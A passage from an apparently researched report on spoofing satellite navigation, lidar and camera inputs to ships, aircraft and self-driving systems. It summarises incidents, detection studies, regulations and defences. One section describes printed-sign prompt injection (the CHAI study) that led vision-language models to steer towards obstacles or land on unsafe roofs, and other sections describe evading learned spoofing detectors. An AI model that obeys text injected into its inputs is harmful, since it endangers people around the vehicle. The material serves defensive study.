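An alarm set to go off at a gap of 20 metres would never sound, because the false GNSS positions also shift the filter's own reference. The merged position would drift at the full 0.5 metres a second and be almost 900 metres off after half an hour. To catch the drift, the designer has to keep a second inertial estimate that GNSS never corrects, and compare the two over a longer period.

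Attackers can also exploit the moments when a filter relies most on GNSS. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen and colleagues attacked the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which merged GNSS with inertial sensors and lidar. Their method probed for periods when the other sensors' readings were uncertain, then rapidly increased the false offset. On recorded drives, it moved the position estimate far enough within two minutes to take a car off the road at least 97% of the time. The researchers chose the best attack settings for each recording, which a real attacker would first have to find.

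Cryptography can also help. In July 2025, Europe's Galileo system began an official service that lets civilian receivers check whether the data in a signal came from a satellite. However, an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. Receivers use a signal's delay to measure distance, so these late signals can produce a false position.

### The grounding of MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia, sailing from Sudan to Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Nobody was hurt, but the salvage took more than five weeks and the damage cost millions of dollars.

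Anna Raymaker, a cybersecurity researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in The Conversation's *When GPS Lies at Sea* that the ship seemed to its navigators to jump hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction. The navigators became disoriented, and the ship eventually ran aground.

A crew that knows its displayed position is false still has to find the true one. Raymaker and colleagues interviewed professional mariners about such incidents. Many said that their ships carried no paper charts and that people rarely practised navigating by the stars. One said, "If you don't have charts and you're being spoofed, you're a little screwed." The mariners' cybersecurity training had dealt almost entirely with phishing emails and USB drives. They had checklists for broken equipment but often none for interference, and they found it hard to tell interference from a fault.

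The evidence that spoofing caused the grounding comes mainly from companies that track ships using the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course to others nearby. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that Windward, which uses AI to analyse shipping data, considered spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, a captain at Pole Star Global concluded more firmly that GPS interference caused the grounding, according to *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025). That article calls the interference jamming but describes fake signals that gave the crew a wrong position, which is spoofing.

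AIS tracks are good evidence that the ship's receiver was wrong, because AIS broadcasts whatever position the receiver computes. They can't show what the officers were looking at or why radar did not prevent the accident. In May 2025 the cause was still under investigation and the owner had not commented, according to Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia*. No official finding is publicly known.

A later discovery strengthens the case for spoofing. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, found that other ships had shown the same false tracks near Port Sudan months earlier. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier Charmous appeared to leave its real route and follow a perfectly straight line. At least 11 other ships within 50 km were displaced in the same way at overlapping times. The false tracks matched MSC Antonia's latitude to the fifth decimal place,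 which is about one metre. (The study describes the events as five months apart, but there are fewer than four months between 21 January and 10 May.)

Two unrelated faults are unlikely to match to the metre, so the same transmitter, or at least the same settings, was probably used both times. The match also means that somebody could have warned ships about the area before the grounding.

### Spoofing around the Strait of Hormuz

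The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within two weeks, thousands of vessels in the Persian Gulf had experienced interference, and commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had almost stopped, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*. Rockets and drones also kept ships away, so spoofing was not the only cause of the stoppage. Ships and their crews were still trapped in the Gulf in late May, when the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, asked its members to support their evacuation, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

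Screens showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that the circles are probably the default pattern of certain cheap spoofing devices. He was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible and suspected that the transmitter was on a tall tower or a tethered balloon.

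One tower could cover the narrowest part of the strait, which is 21 miles wide. Raymaker and colleagues estimate a ground transmitter's reach in kilometres as

d ≈ 4.12(√hₜ + √hᵣ),

where hₜ and hᵣ are the heights in metres of the transmitter and the ship's antenna. A 100-metre tower and an antenna 30 metres above the water give about 64 km, or 40 miles. A balloon at 1,000 metres would reach about 150 km.

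An experienced crew will realise that their ship's position is false if the display shows it circling over land, and they can steer by eye and by radar, which doesn't depend on GPS. The bigger problem is that other ships' AIS also broadcasts false positions, so a captain's display shows many vessels in the wrong places. On an average day before the war, 130 to 150 ships passed through the strait, and the largest need kilometres to slow down or turn.

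Humphreys estimates that the receivers on ships are about 15 years out of date. Some use only GPS on a single frequency, while a smartphone can use four satellite systems on two or three frequencies. A captain could bring a better receiver aboard, but if the ship then collided, the insurer might refuse to pay because nobody had approved the device.

Switching off GNSS is not simple either, because other equipment on board is connected to it. The Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 specialists and 300 captains for a report published in January 2026. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) reproduces the institute's summary, which lists radar, radios, speed logs, ship's clocks and satellite links among the connected equipment. Many of these don't need GNSS for their main function. This weakens the usual advice to check GNSS against other instruments, since those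 instruments may be using the same false signal.

### Front Eagle and the limits of coincidence

On 17 June 2025, during an earlier conflict between Iran and Israel, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates and caught fire. Interference in the area had increased, and many commentators linked it to the collision.

The UAE's energy ministry instead blamed the collision, on preliminary information, on a navigational misjudgement by one of the vessels (Aletihad, 2025). Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says* noted that the ministry drew no link to the interference. Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, and the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security information to shipping, also blamed navigational error. Lloyd's List's *Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz* called that the most likely cause too. No final inquiry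 report is publicly known.

The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reproduces an article in *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding*. The article says that nobody has determined how much interference contributed, but that it "unquestionably played a role". It argues that false positions could have misled an autopilot or added to the crew's workload at night. Both are possible, but the article gives no evidence that either happened. It also describes a common way for two ships to collide without interference, in which both turn to avoid each other and turn the same way.

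The article cites AIS plots that show both tankers turning towards each other just before the collision. Those plots use positions from the ships' own receivers, so they are poor evidence if the receivers were being spoofed. Investigators would learn more from radar recordings and each ship's log of compass headings and rudder orders. If a rudder moved because an autopilot was following a false position, the logs should show it.

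### Finding spoofing in the reports of 367,000 ships

Most spoofing never leads to an accident, so Raymaker and colleagues looked for it in Automatic Identification System (AIS) data. They analysed reports sent by more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

For each ship, a Kalman filter predicted the next position from the earlier ones. The researchers flagged a report if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots, or put the ship on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of the reports in a half-hour window were implausible. Then they drew a line from the ship's last good position before each episode to the first good one after it. They marked a zone where lines from several ships crossed close together. A broken transmitter affects only one ship, so it does not create a zone. The method was not trained on examples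 of spoofing.

The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, with a median length of 40 minutes, and grouped them into 31 zones.

| Strength of evidence | Zones | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing with outside corroboration | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asia |
| Distinctive pattern, not previously reported | 9 | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
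| Suggestive only | 9 | Inland rivers in China and Russia, Atlantic and Adriatic |

Dozens of ships off Gaza appeared to jump to the same spot near an airport in Jordan, which is consistent with a single transmitter giving them all the same position. The jumps came in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. Air defences were probably trying to mislead drones and missiles with a signal that also affected ships.

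The method seems to raise few false alarms. In 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing, it typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels. The grading is less certain, because it relied on the judgement of researchers who knew which zone they were grading. The nine zones in the middle row include one in the Baltic region that had irregular jumps during a single short period. Irregular jumps are the hardest to distinguish from harmless errors, according to the study.

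The Gulf of Mexico zone is also puzzling because it is far from any war. On 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships there jumped north-south and east-west in sync. The team found the same jumps in a separate public dataset, so an error in the commercial data is unlikely. They suggest that US forces may have been testing or using spoofing equipment, but have no direct evidence.

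Spoofing is probably more widespread than these figures suggest, because the method ignores short episodes and small displacements. It would also miss the slow drift described above, even after the error had grown to many kilometres. The filter updates its prediction with every report, so it would treat the extra 0.5 metres a second as part of the ship's speed. According to Windward, the average false jump in early 2025 was 6,300 km, but that figure is also biased towards large jumps, because those are the ones people find.

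In this data, spoofing at Hormuz was already continuous more than a year before the 2026 war. Raymaker and colleagues present this as a sign that such monitoring could give early warning. It could show captains where spoofing is likely, but it could not have shown when a war would begin.

Some crews falsify their own positions. The tanker Hyperion, which several governments sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, appeared at false inland positions near Vladivostok while nearby ships reported normally. The study identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably done the same, depending on how strict the criteria were. Broadcasting a false track is a safer way to hide than turning off AIS, which attracts the attention of insurers and ports.

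### From a false position to a terrain warning

An aircraft's GNSS receiver supplies many systems at once, and a false position or time can affect them in different ways.

Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map and sound an alarm if there is high ground ahead. If spoofing places the aircraft over mountains on that map, the pilots may hear an order to pull up while flying safely over the sea. More dangerously, the system may give no warning if the false position is over a plain while the aircraft is approaching a ridge. Older warning functions measure height above the ground directly by radio and keep working, but they don't detect terrain ahead, so in steep country the warning can come too late. Repeated false alarms also make pilots slower to respond to a real warning, which may leave them only seconds to act.

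An aircraft's false position also goes into ADS-B, the aviation counterpart of AIS, which broadcasts it to controllers and other aircraft. If the navigation computer uses GNSS to correct the inertial system, the false position can corrupt the inertial system too, and the error may remain after the aircraft has left the affected area. A false time can make the aircraft's clock wrong, and digital messages between pilots and controllers may then fail because their time stamps do not match.

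Official figures show a steep rise in interference, though they count different things. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal in airlines' flight data rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of interference in 2025 by late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. Such reports depend on pilots noticing a problem and filing a form, so they are more likely to capture a lost signal than a plausible false one. Pilots may also report more as awareness grows.

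### The air ambulance crash in New Mexico

On 14 May 2026 a King Air C90 air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. It was flying from Roswell to Ruidoso to collect a patient. AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* summarises the first findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

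The interference was jamming by the US military, which had announced it in advance, and the crew's pre-flight briefing mentioned it. About eight minutes into the flight, the crew told controllers that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. Three other aircraft reported the same loss around then. Controllers asked the military to stop, and the aircraft's ADS-B reports returned to their normal rate. The reports became sparse again after controllers told the military it could resume.

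The crew then reported Ruidoso in sight and accepted a visual approach on a clear, moonless night. On the way down, the aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains at about 9,950 feet, 230 feet below a radio station on the summit. The weather station at the destination was out of service, so the pilots had no local air pressure setting for their altimeters. Without it, they were not allowed to fly either instrument approach, which would have guided them down.

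The NTSB has not given a probable cause or linked any of these facts to the accident. Loss of GPS could have contributed if it disabled a terrain warning or left the pilots unsure of their distance from the mountains. But a crew flying visually on a moonless night could also hit an unlit ridge with GPS working normally, and the failed weather station had already made the safer approaches unavailable.

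A tracking unit on board recorded a GPS altitude about 600 feet above the ADS-B altitude. This difference is not evidence of spoofing, because ADS-B normally transmits an altitude based on standard air pressure, and the true altitude can be several hundred feet higher in warm air. The final report, with a probable cause, usually takes up to two years.

### When no crew is on board

No public account of these events mentions AI in the navigation equipment of the ships or the King Air. GNSS receivers, AIS, chart displays and ordinary autopilots run on conventional software. The only AI the accounts mention was ashore, where Windward used it to analyse ship tracks.

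At Hormuz, an officer whose display shows the ship crossing an airport can still look out of the window and see that the position is false. Software that steers a ship without a crew lacks this check, so it has to detect the false position itself and determine how to respond. A large ship needs one to two nautical miles to stop or change course significantly, or four to eight minutes at 15 knots.

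As with insulin dosing, a safety envelope helps only if it uses measurements other than the one being falsified. A rule that keeps the ship 500 metres from any charted shoal is useless if the position is 900 metres off, but a rule based on measured depth would still work. If an echo sounder measures 20 metres of water where the chart shows 200, either the position or the chart is wrong. Near a steep reef, however, the ship may run aground before the software can act on the difference.

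The software also has to avoid other vessels. If it relies on the positions ships broadcast over AIS, false reports could make it steer around ships that do not exist or towards real ones. Radar and cameras detect vessels independently of AIS, although attackers can mislead cameras and lidar too.

If a person ashore takes control, they may see only the same false position. They could also lose contact when the ship needs help if the satellite link depends on GNSS. Stopping the ship requires care too, because the software that holds a ship in place against wind and current often uses GNSS. If the false position drifted slowly, the software would move the ship towards the danger.

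### Detectors that learn to recognise spoofing

Researchers have trained models to detect false signals using clues such as unusual strength, a distorted shape, or a growing gap between the positions given by GNSS and inertial sensors. These models can detect combinations of small clues that a fixed threshold would miss. On drones, some systems compare the movement seen by the camera with the movement measured by GNSS.

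Many tests of such models use TEXBAT, a public collection of recorded spoofing attacks that Humphreys's laboratory released in 2012. Detection rates above 95% are common in this literature, but TEXBAT contains fewer than ten attack scenarios. If developers train and test a model on different parts of the same recording, it may learn that recording's peculiarities, and its score is a poor guide to how well it would detect an unfamiliar transmitter near a busy port.

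A detector that checks the signal once a second and is wrong only 0.1% of the time raises about 86 false alarms a day. Developers can require several suspicious results in a row before the detector raises an alarm, which reduces false alarms but gives an attacker more time.

Learned detectors can also be attacked, though published attacks are rarer than tests of the detectors' accuracy and mostly take place in simulation. Someone who knows how a model works could in principle adjust the false signals until the model accepts them, which would be an adversarial example sent by radio. This is harder than altering a stored image, because reflections, noise and the ship's movement change the signal before it reaches the receiver. A patient attacker may not need such precision and can instead keep each change smaller than those the model has learned to reject.

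Retraining is a risk here too. In parts of the Black Sea, spoofing continued for days at a time, and a detector that retrains on recent signals there could learn to treat spoofed signals as normal. Checking the direction the signals come from requires no training data, so it complements a learned model well.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first code for cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human intervention. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface*, 2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force on 1 January 2032.

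Several provisions in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) are relevant to false inputs, whether the software is learned or conventional. The risk assessment should cover cyber incidents and consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and the protections should consist mainly of independent layers. Spoofing is such an event, since one false signal can reach the autopilot, the AIS and the clock together. Two GNSS receivers would not be independent layers in the sense the provision intends, because the same false signal can mislead both.

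Each autonomous system should also detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. If the ship as a whole can no longer stay within its limits, it should enter a fallback state defined and tested beforehand. Jamming would usually trigger this response because the loss of position is obvious, but a plausible false position might not, since all the software's readings would look normal. The requirement therefore gives limited protection against false positions unless the designers add a check that does not rely on GNSS.

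The IMO has also approved a more secure alternative to AIS, the VHF data exchange system, under rules expected to apply from 1 January 2028. It adds authentication, which should stop an outsider from inventing a ship or impersonating one. Authenticated messages would still carry a false position if the ship's receiver were spoofed or its crew falsified its track.

### EASA's proposals on AI in aviation

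EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, which are non-binding, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and assist a person or work with one, so it excludes aircraft that fly themselves without supervision. EASA planned further proposals to apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

The proposal builds on a 2024 concept paper that addresses false inputs in two ways. Applicants should define the range of conditions in which an AI component is meant to work and monitor whether its inputs stay within that range. They should also identify security threats specific to machine learning, including data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. For a model that helps pilots land, this could mean testing it with false positions as well as with fog and glare.

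Monitoring the range of inputs has the same weakness in an aircraft as on a ship. A model could accept a false position 900 metres from the true one because it is still an ordinary position within the model's approved conditions. EASA's AI proposals also don't cover conventional GNSS receivers or terrain warning systems, which come under the existing airworthiness rules. An airline could fit an AI component that met all the proposed requirements and still feed it data from the same receiver that attackers already spoof.

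## Road signs, lane markings and text that mislead driving software

A strip of tape or a printed sign may be enough to mislead a car's driving software, whereas spoofing a satellite receiver takes a transmitter. The car's computers keep working normally, because the false information comes in through the camera.

Driving software depends on AI to recognise what its sensors pick up. Nearly all known attacks on it took place in experiments, though some used production cars.

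### From the camera to the steering wheel

*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, divides the software into three stages. Perception identifies objects in sensor data. One neural network draws boxes around objects in each camera image and gives each box a label, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. Another finds objects in the three-dimensional cloud of points that lidar, a sensor, builds by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Planning works out where the car is, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control turns the path into commands to steer, accelerate or brake.

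Each stage relies on the one before it. If stickers on the road make a straight lane seem to bend by two degrees, the planner follows the false lane, and after 20 metres the car is 0.7 metres to one side. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it is about to cross the line, even though the planning and control software worked correctly.

Some makers have merged the stages of their driving software. Since 2024, Tesla's most advanced driving software has used a single neural network that turns video into driving commands. A physical change to the scene still reaches the software through the cameras, but it may be harder to find out afterwards which step went wrong.

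### Early demonstrations

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. In video from a moving car, the researchers' own classifier, which did not control the car, mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in about 85% of frames. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits them with the first study of how well sign classifiers withstand such physical changes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road.

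In 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, stuck a few small markers on a road. A Tesla on Autopilot followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that a driver can take over at any time.

In 2020 the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to speed up. Mobileye answered that a person could misread the sign too.

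Tesla had stopped fitting Mobileye cameras to new cars years before McAfee's test, and McAfee found that the same trick did not work on a newer Mobileye camera. Tesla has also replaced the Autopilot software that Tencent tested. The demonstrations show that particular versions could fail, but carmakers publish little about their defences against such attacks, so it is unclear whether today's cars would fail in the same way.

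### Attacks on signs in production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, was the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign recognition. It tested five car models using attacks from earlier papers, which had mostly reported results on academic models. The test included hiding attacks, which make the software miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it recognise a sign that isn't there.

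The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations tested and worked every time in the other two. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign once they have recognised it. The stored sign is tied to the car's location, so it stays on the display even if the camera temporarily stops detecting it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to keep the camera from recognising it during the whole approach, while a single moment of false recognition may be enough to make a fake sign appear.

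Suppose the camera gets 20 looks at a sign as the car approaches, and one recognition is enough for the system to remember it. If a hiding attack works on 90% of looks, and each look is independent of the others, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

An appearing attack that works on only 10% of looks succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Successive images of a sign are similar, so the results of trying to recognize it in each one are not really independent, and a real system may require several recognitions before it accepts a sign. Both would reduce the contrast between hiding and appearing attacks. But the success rate per image, the usual measure in earlier papers, can still make a hiding attack look far stronger than it is and an appearing attack far weaker.

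Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, developed a more effective appearing attack. They used an AI image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that the software classifies as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign.

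The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times in each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the display. After every pass, they moved the car away to clear its memory so that one success could not carry over to the next run. One car showed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning about children crossing. Overall, the attack worked on 97% of passes.

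The attack worked on cars whose software the researchers could not inspect, partly because they designed the pictures to fool many different models. In simulated images, their false stop signs fooled eight detectors an average of 82.7% of the time. An older attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against the detector it was designed for, but averaged 17% across all eight.

One detector recognised the new picture from 30 metres away but the older picture from only about 15 metres, which gives a car at 50 km/h roughly one second to react. In a driving simulator, the car stopped unnecessarily for the new picture in all ten runs and never stopped for the older ones.

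The pictures were more conspicuous than the paper suggests. Although only 21% of 121 people thought they were looking at a real sign, fewer than half (41%) thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Most drivers might not worry about a strange poster beside the road, but a road inspector could notice it.

The evidence from these two studies is mixed on whether laboratory attacks transfer to the road. A success rate on a research model is a poor guide to how any particular car will respond, and most older attacks fail on most cars. But the 6.67% is an average over a particular selection of cars and attacks, and an attack can still work every time on an individual car. The 97% result makes false signs a more realistic concern than hidden ones.

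The consequences on the road are less clear, because Ma and colleagues recorded what the production cars displayed but not whether they braked. Many cars only show the driver the speed limit or require the driver to confirm it before the cruise control changes speed. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway is more dangerous in a car that changes speed automatically.

### Printed commands for vision-language models

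Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to handle situations that rarely appear in training data. The model processes the camera images, reasons in words and issues a command such as "stop". Unlike ordinary sign recognition, which can only choose from a list of known signs, it can read any text in the scene. This exposes the vehicle to the same kind of prompt injection that works through medical images.

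In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put commands on signs that a vehicle's camera would see. They attacked four systems: DriveLM, a research system for driving; CloudTrack, which helps a drone find a vehicle from a description; a drone that had to choose a roof for an emergency landing; and a small robot car. Each ran on GPT-4o or InternVL2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download.

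Plain signs with obvious commands often failed, so the researchers had a language model propose short phrases and learn from the ones that didn't work. A search program then looked for the combination of words and colours that worked across many images of similar scenes. The attacker must know the vehicle's task and the instructions its maker gave the model, and be able to send test images to the same model. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or the vehicle's computers.

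The table shows how often the models gave the output the attacker wanted on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong command without any attack, so the sign added only 18 percentage points in the driving task. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without an attack but was easier to hijack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. If they are right, as models get better at reading signs, they could also become easier to command, unless their makers train them to recognize which signs to ignore.

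Another robot blocked the robot car's way, so the right command was to stop. The researchers printed their signs and photographed the scene from the car's position in different lighting. Without a sign, GPT-4o output the command to go ahead 4% of the time. With a sign on the other robot, it did so 88% of the time, and with a sign beside the route, 93%. The figures for InternVL2.5 were 17%, 54% and 42%.

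In a simulated city, a drone always landed on the safer of two roofs until researchers put a sign on the dangerous one labeling it safe. The drone then landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of flights, although its view of the sign kept changing as it descended.

GPT-4o's written reasoning shows that it had identified the danger. In one example, it described the robot in front and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. In a driving scene, it recognised pedestrians on the crossing and still output a command to turn towards them. A better pedestrian detector would not have prevented this, because the model made its mistake later, when weighing the sign against the other evidence.

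The choice of words mattered more than the colours. On the landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6% of the time when the signs had poor wording and optimised colours, 26% with good wording and plain colours, and 73% with good wording and optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the paper's examples, which could help an attacker hide the meaning from passers-by. Simulated rain reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 91% to 80% on the tracking task and made almost no difference on the landing task.

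These results come from just over a hundred images and two models that newer ones have since replaced. DriveLM is also a research system. Vision-language models have reached production cars, including those of the Chinese maker Li Auto, but Burbano and colleagues did not test a production system.

More recent work suggests the weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which deals with household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text that makes a robot's model reason for much longer than necessary. A correct answer can then come too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres for each second of delay.

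### Defences against misleading text

Burbano and colleagues discussed several defences but tested none. A filter could check the image for instructions or the output for signs of hijacking. Makers could also train the model to distrust such instructions, or adapt methods that provably limit the influence of any small part of an image.

The simplest filter, removing all text from the image, would not work because a driving system needs to read road signs, and at roadworks it may have to follow a worker's handwritten board. Verifying who put up each sign would not work on a public street either, because the car can't be given a complete list in advance of everyone who might legitimately direct traffic.

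*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) proposes a more selective method. It finds the text most likely to affect the answer to the current question, replaces it with two different, irrelevant texts, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same across the edited images. In tests on four models, the method recovered 67.9% to 75.0% of the answers that an attack had made wrong, and it did harm in about 1% of cases or fewer.

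The method was not designed for driving and could cause problems there. When the model is asked whether to stop, the text most likely to affect its answer is often the word on a genuine stop sign. Replacing that word could produce two edited images that both lead to the same wrong answer. The method also has to query the model several times while the car keeps moving.

A designer could instead limit what text can make the car do, as a safety envelope limits an insulin dose. A sign might make the car slow down or stop, but no sign could cancel a stop for a pedestrian detected by the camera or lidar. An attacker could still stop the car with a false sign, which is dangerous on a motorway, but the rule would have prevented the worst driving errors in the CHAI experiments if it had run outside the language model.

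### False lidar points

Lidar cannot read signs, but it measures distance much more accurately than a camera. It calculates the distance d to an object from the time t between a pulse and its echo,

d = c·t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. An echo from 30 metres away takes about 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's laser sends a pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, where there may be nothing at all.

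*ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated lidar attacks for testing driving software, assumes an attacker with a laser beside the road. The laser can add thousands of false points to a single scan, enough to form the shape of a car, and can also remove the points from a real object. The attacker needs to know how the lidar scans, which is public information, but nothing about the driving software's model. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are unlikely to detect this attack or others that send false signals to a sensor.

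*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports earlier findings that false objects can persist over time and look plausible to the later stages of the software. A filter that rejects objects seen in only one scan would therefore not be enough.

An attacker can also jam the lidar by firing pulses much faster than the sensor does, which turns the scan into almost random noise. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), earlier countermeasures could not reliably stop a jammed car from missing pedestrians. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of the returning light instead of the points the sensor computes from it. Most lidars on the market do not give access to that record.

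Many self-driving vehicles also use lidar to track their own position, by finding the movement that best lines up each scan with earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this step. Previous attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features, because buildings and corners elsewhere keep the match stable. The new attack adds a false wall whose shape pushes the match in one consistent direction. The wall moves between scans, but too little for the software to reject it as an error.

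The attack disrupted positioning in built-up areas, in simulation and in a real test. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that a positioning error of just 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway, can take a car out of its lane.

One defence against laser attacks on lidar compares the movement calculated from lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. If the two disagree too much, the vehicle navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends, then restarts lidar positioning. The defence detected position errors caused by the attack with over 90% accuracy. Inertial drift matters less here than on a spoofed ship, because a car may pass a roadside laser in seconds. However, the defence could still miss a false movement that is introduced slowly enough.

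### Combining sensors, and how attackers defeat it

A car with cameras, lidar and radar can check each against the others, which engineers call sensor fusion. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, each marked with a box, and the system looks for boxes that overlap. In early fusion, the system combines the raw data and runs one detector on the result. For example, it can tag each lidar point with the colour and other features of the matching spot in the camera image.

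The designer has to decide how the software responds when its sensors disagree. If an object counts only when both camera and lidar detect it, an attacker must fool both to create a false obstacle but can hide a real one by fooling either. If one sensor is enough, hiding an obstacle requires fooling both, but false lidar points alone can make the car brake. Weighting the sensors by their confidence is a compromise, though an attacker can then target the most trusted one.

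Sensor fusion is a much weaker defence for road signs. Lidar can confirm that a flat plate is on a pole, but it generally can't read the sign. A stored map of speed limits is a more useful second source. It could show that an 85 mph reading is wrong on a road with a 35 mph limit, but it couldn't detect a false temporary limit at roadworks that the map doesn't include.

Attackers have found several ways around sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan recount experiments in which one specially made object misled the camera, lidar and radar together. In a frustum attack, the attacker places false lidar points in line with a real car that the camera has detected. Because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly, its image appears consistent with the false points, and the system may place the car much nearer or farther away than it is.

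In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who creates the same false object in both camera and lidar data. They inserted images of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded road scenes and added matching clusters of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the false object in 85.5% of scenes (88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians).

This is weaker evidence against fusion than the figure suggests. The researchers copied the false objects from real scenes, and a good detector should recognise a convincing copy of a car. The detector was also based on PointPillars, which was originally designed for lidar alone, so its detections may have depended mostly on the lidar points. The experiment also started with perfect false data, whereas a real attacker would have to project the image and fire the laser at the same place within tens of milliseconds, while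 the car moved and sunlight weakened the projection.

There is also little evidence for the opposite assumption, that sensor fusion will stop an attack on one sensor. Sixteen of the 48 studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed proposed a defence based on several sensors, often without testing it against the attack in question. Only six attacked the fusion step itself.

### Whether deception has caused a crash

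No crash has been publicly traced to deliberate deception of driving software. Khan, Islam and Hasan count 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but the count does not separate them by cause.

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco made robotaxis in ordinary traffic stop where they were by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This method required no knowledge of the software, and the protesters wanted to stop the cars, not to make them crash.

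The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare, since someone who wants to cause a crash has easier ways, such as removing a stop sign or dropping an object from a bridge. It is weaker evidence that none has happened because, as with an altered scan, a successful attack could look like an ordinary error once the attacker has taken down the sign or switched off the laser. Investigators would need the original camera images and lidar data from the seconds before the crash to tell the two apart, not just the list of objects the software detected.

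### Whether the rules cover an attack from outside the car

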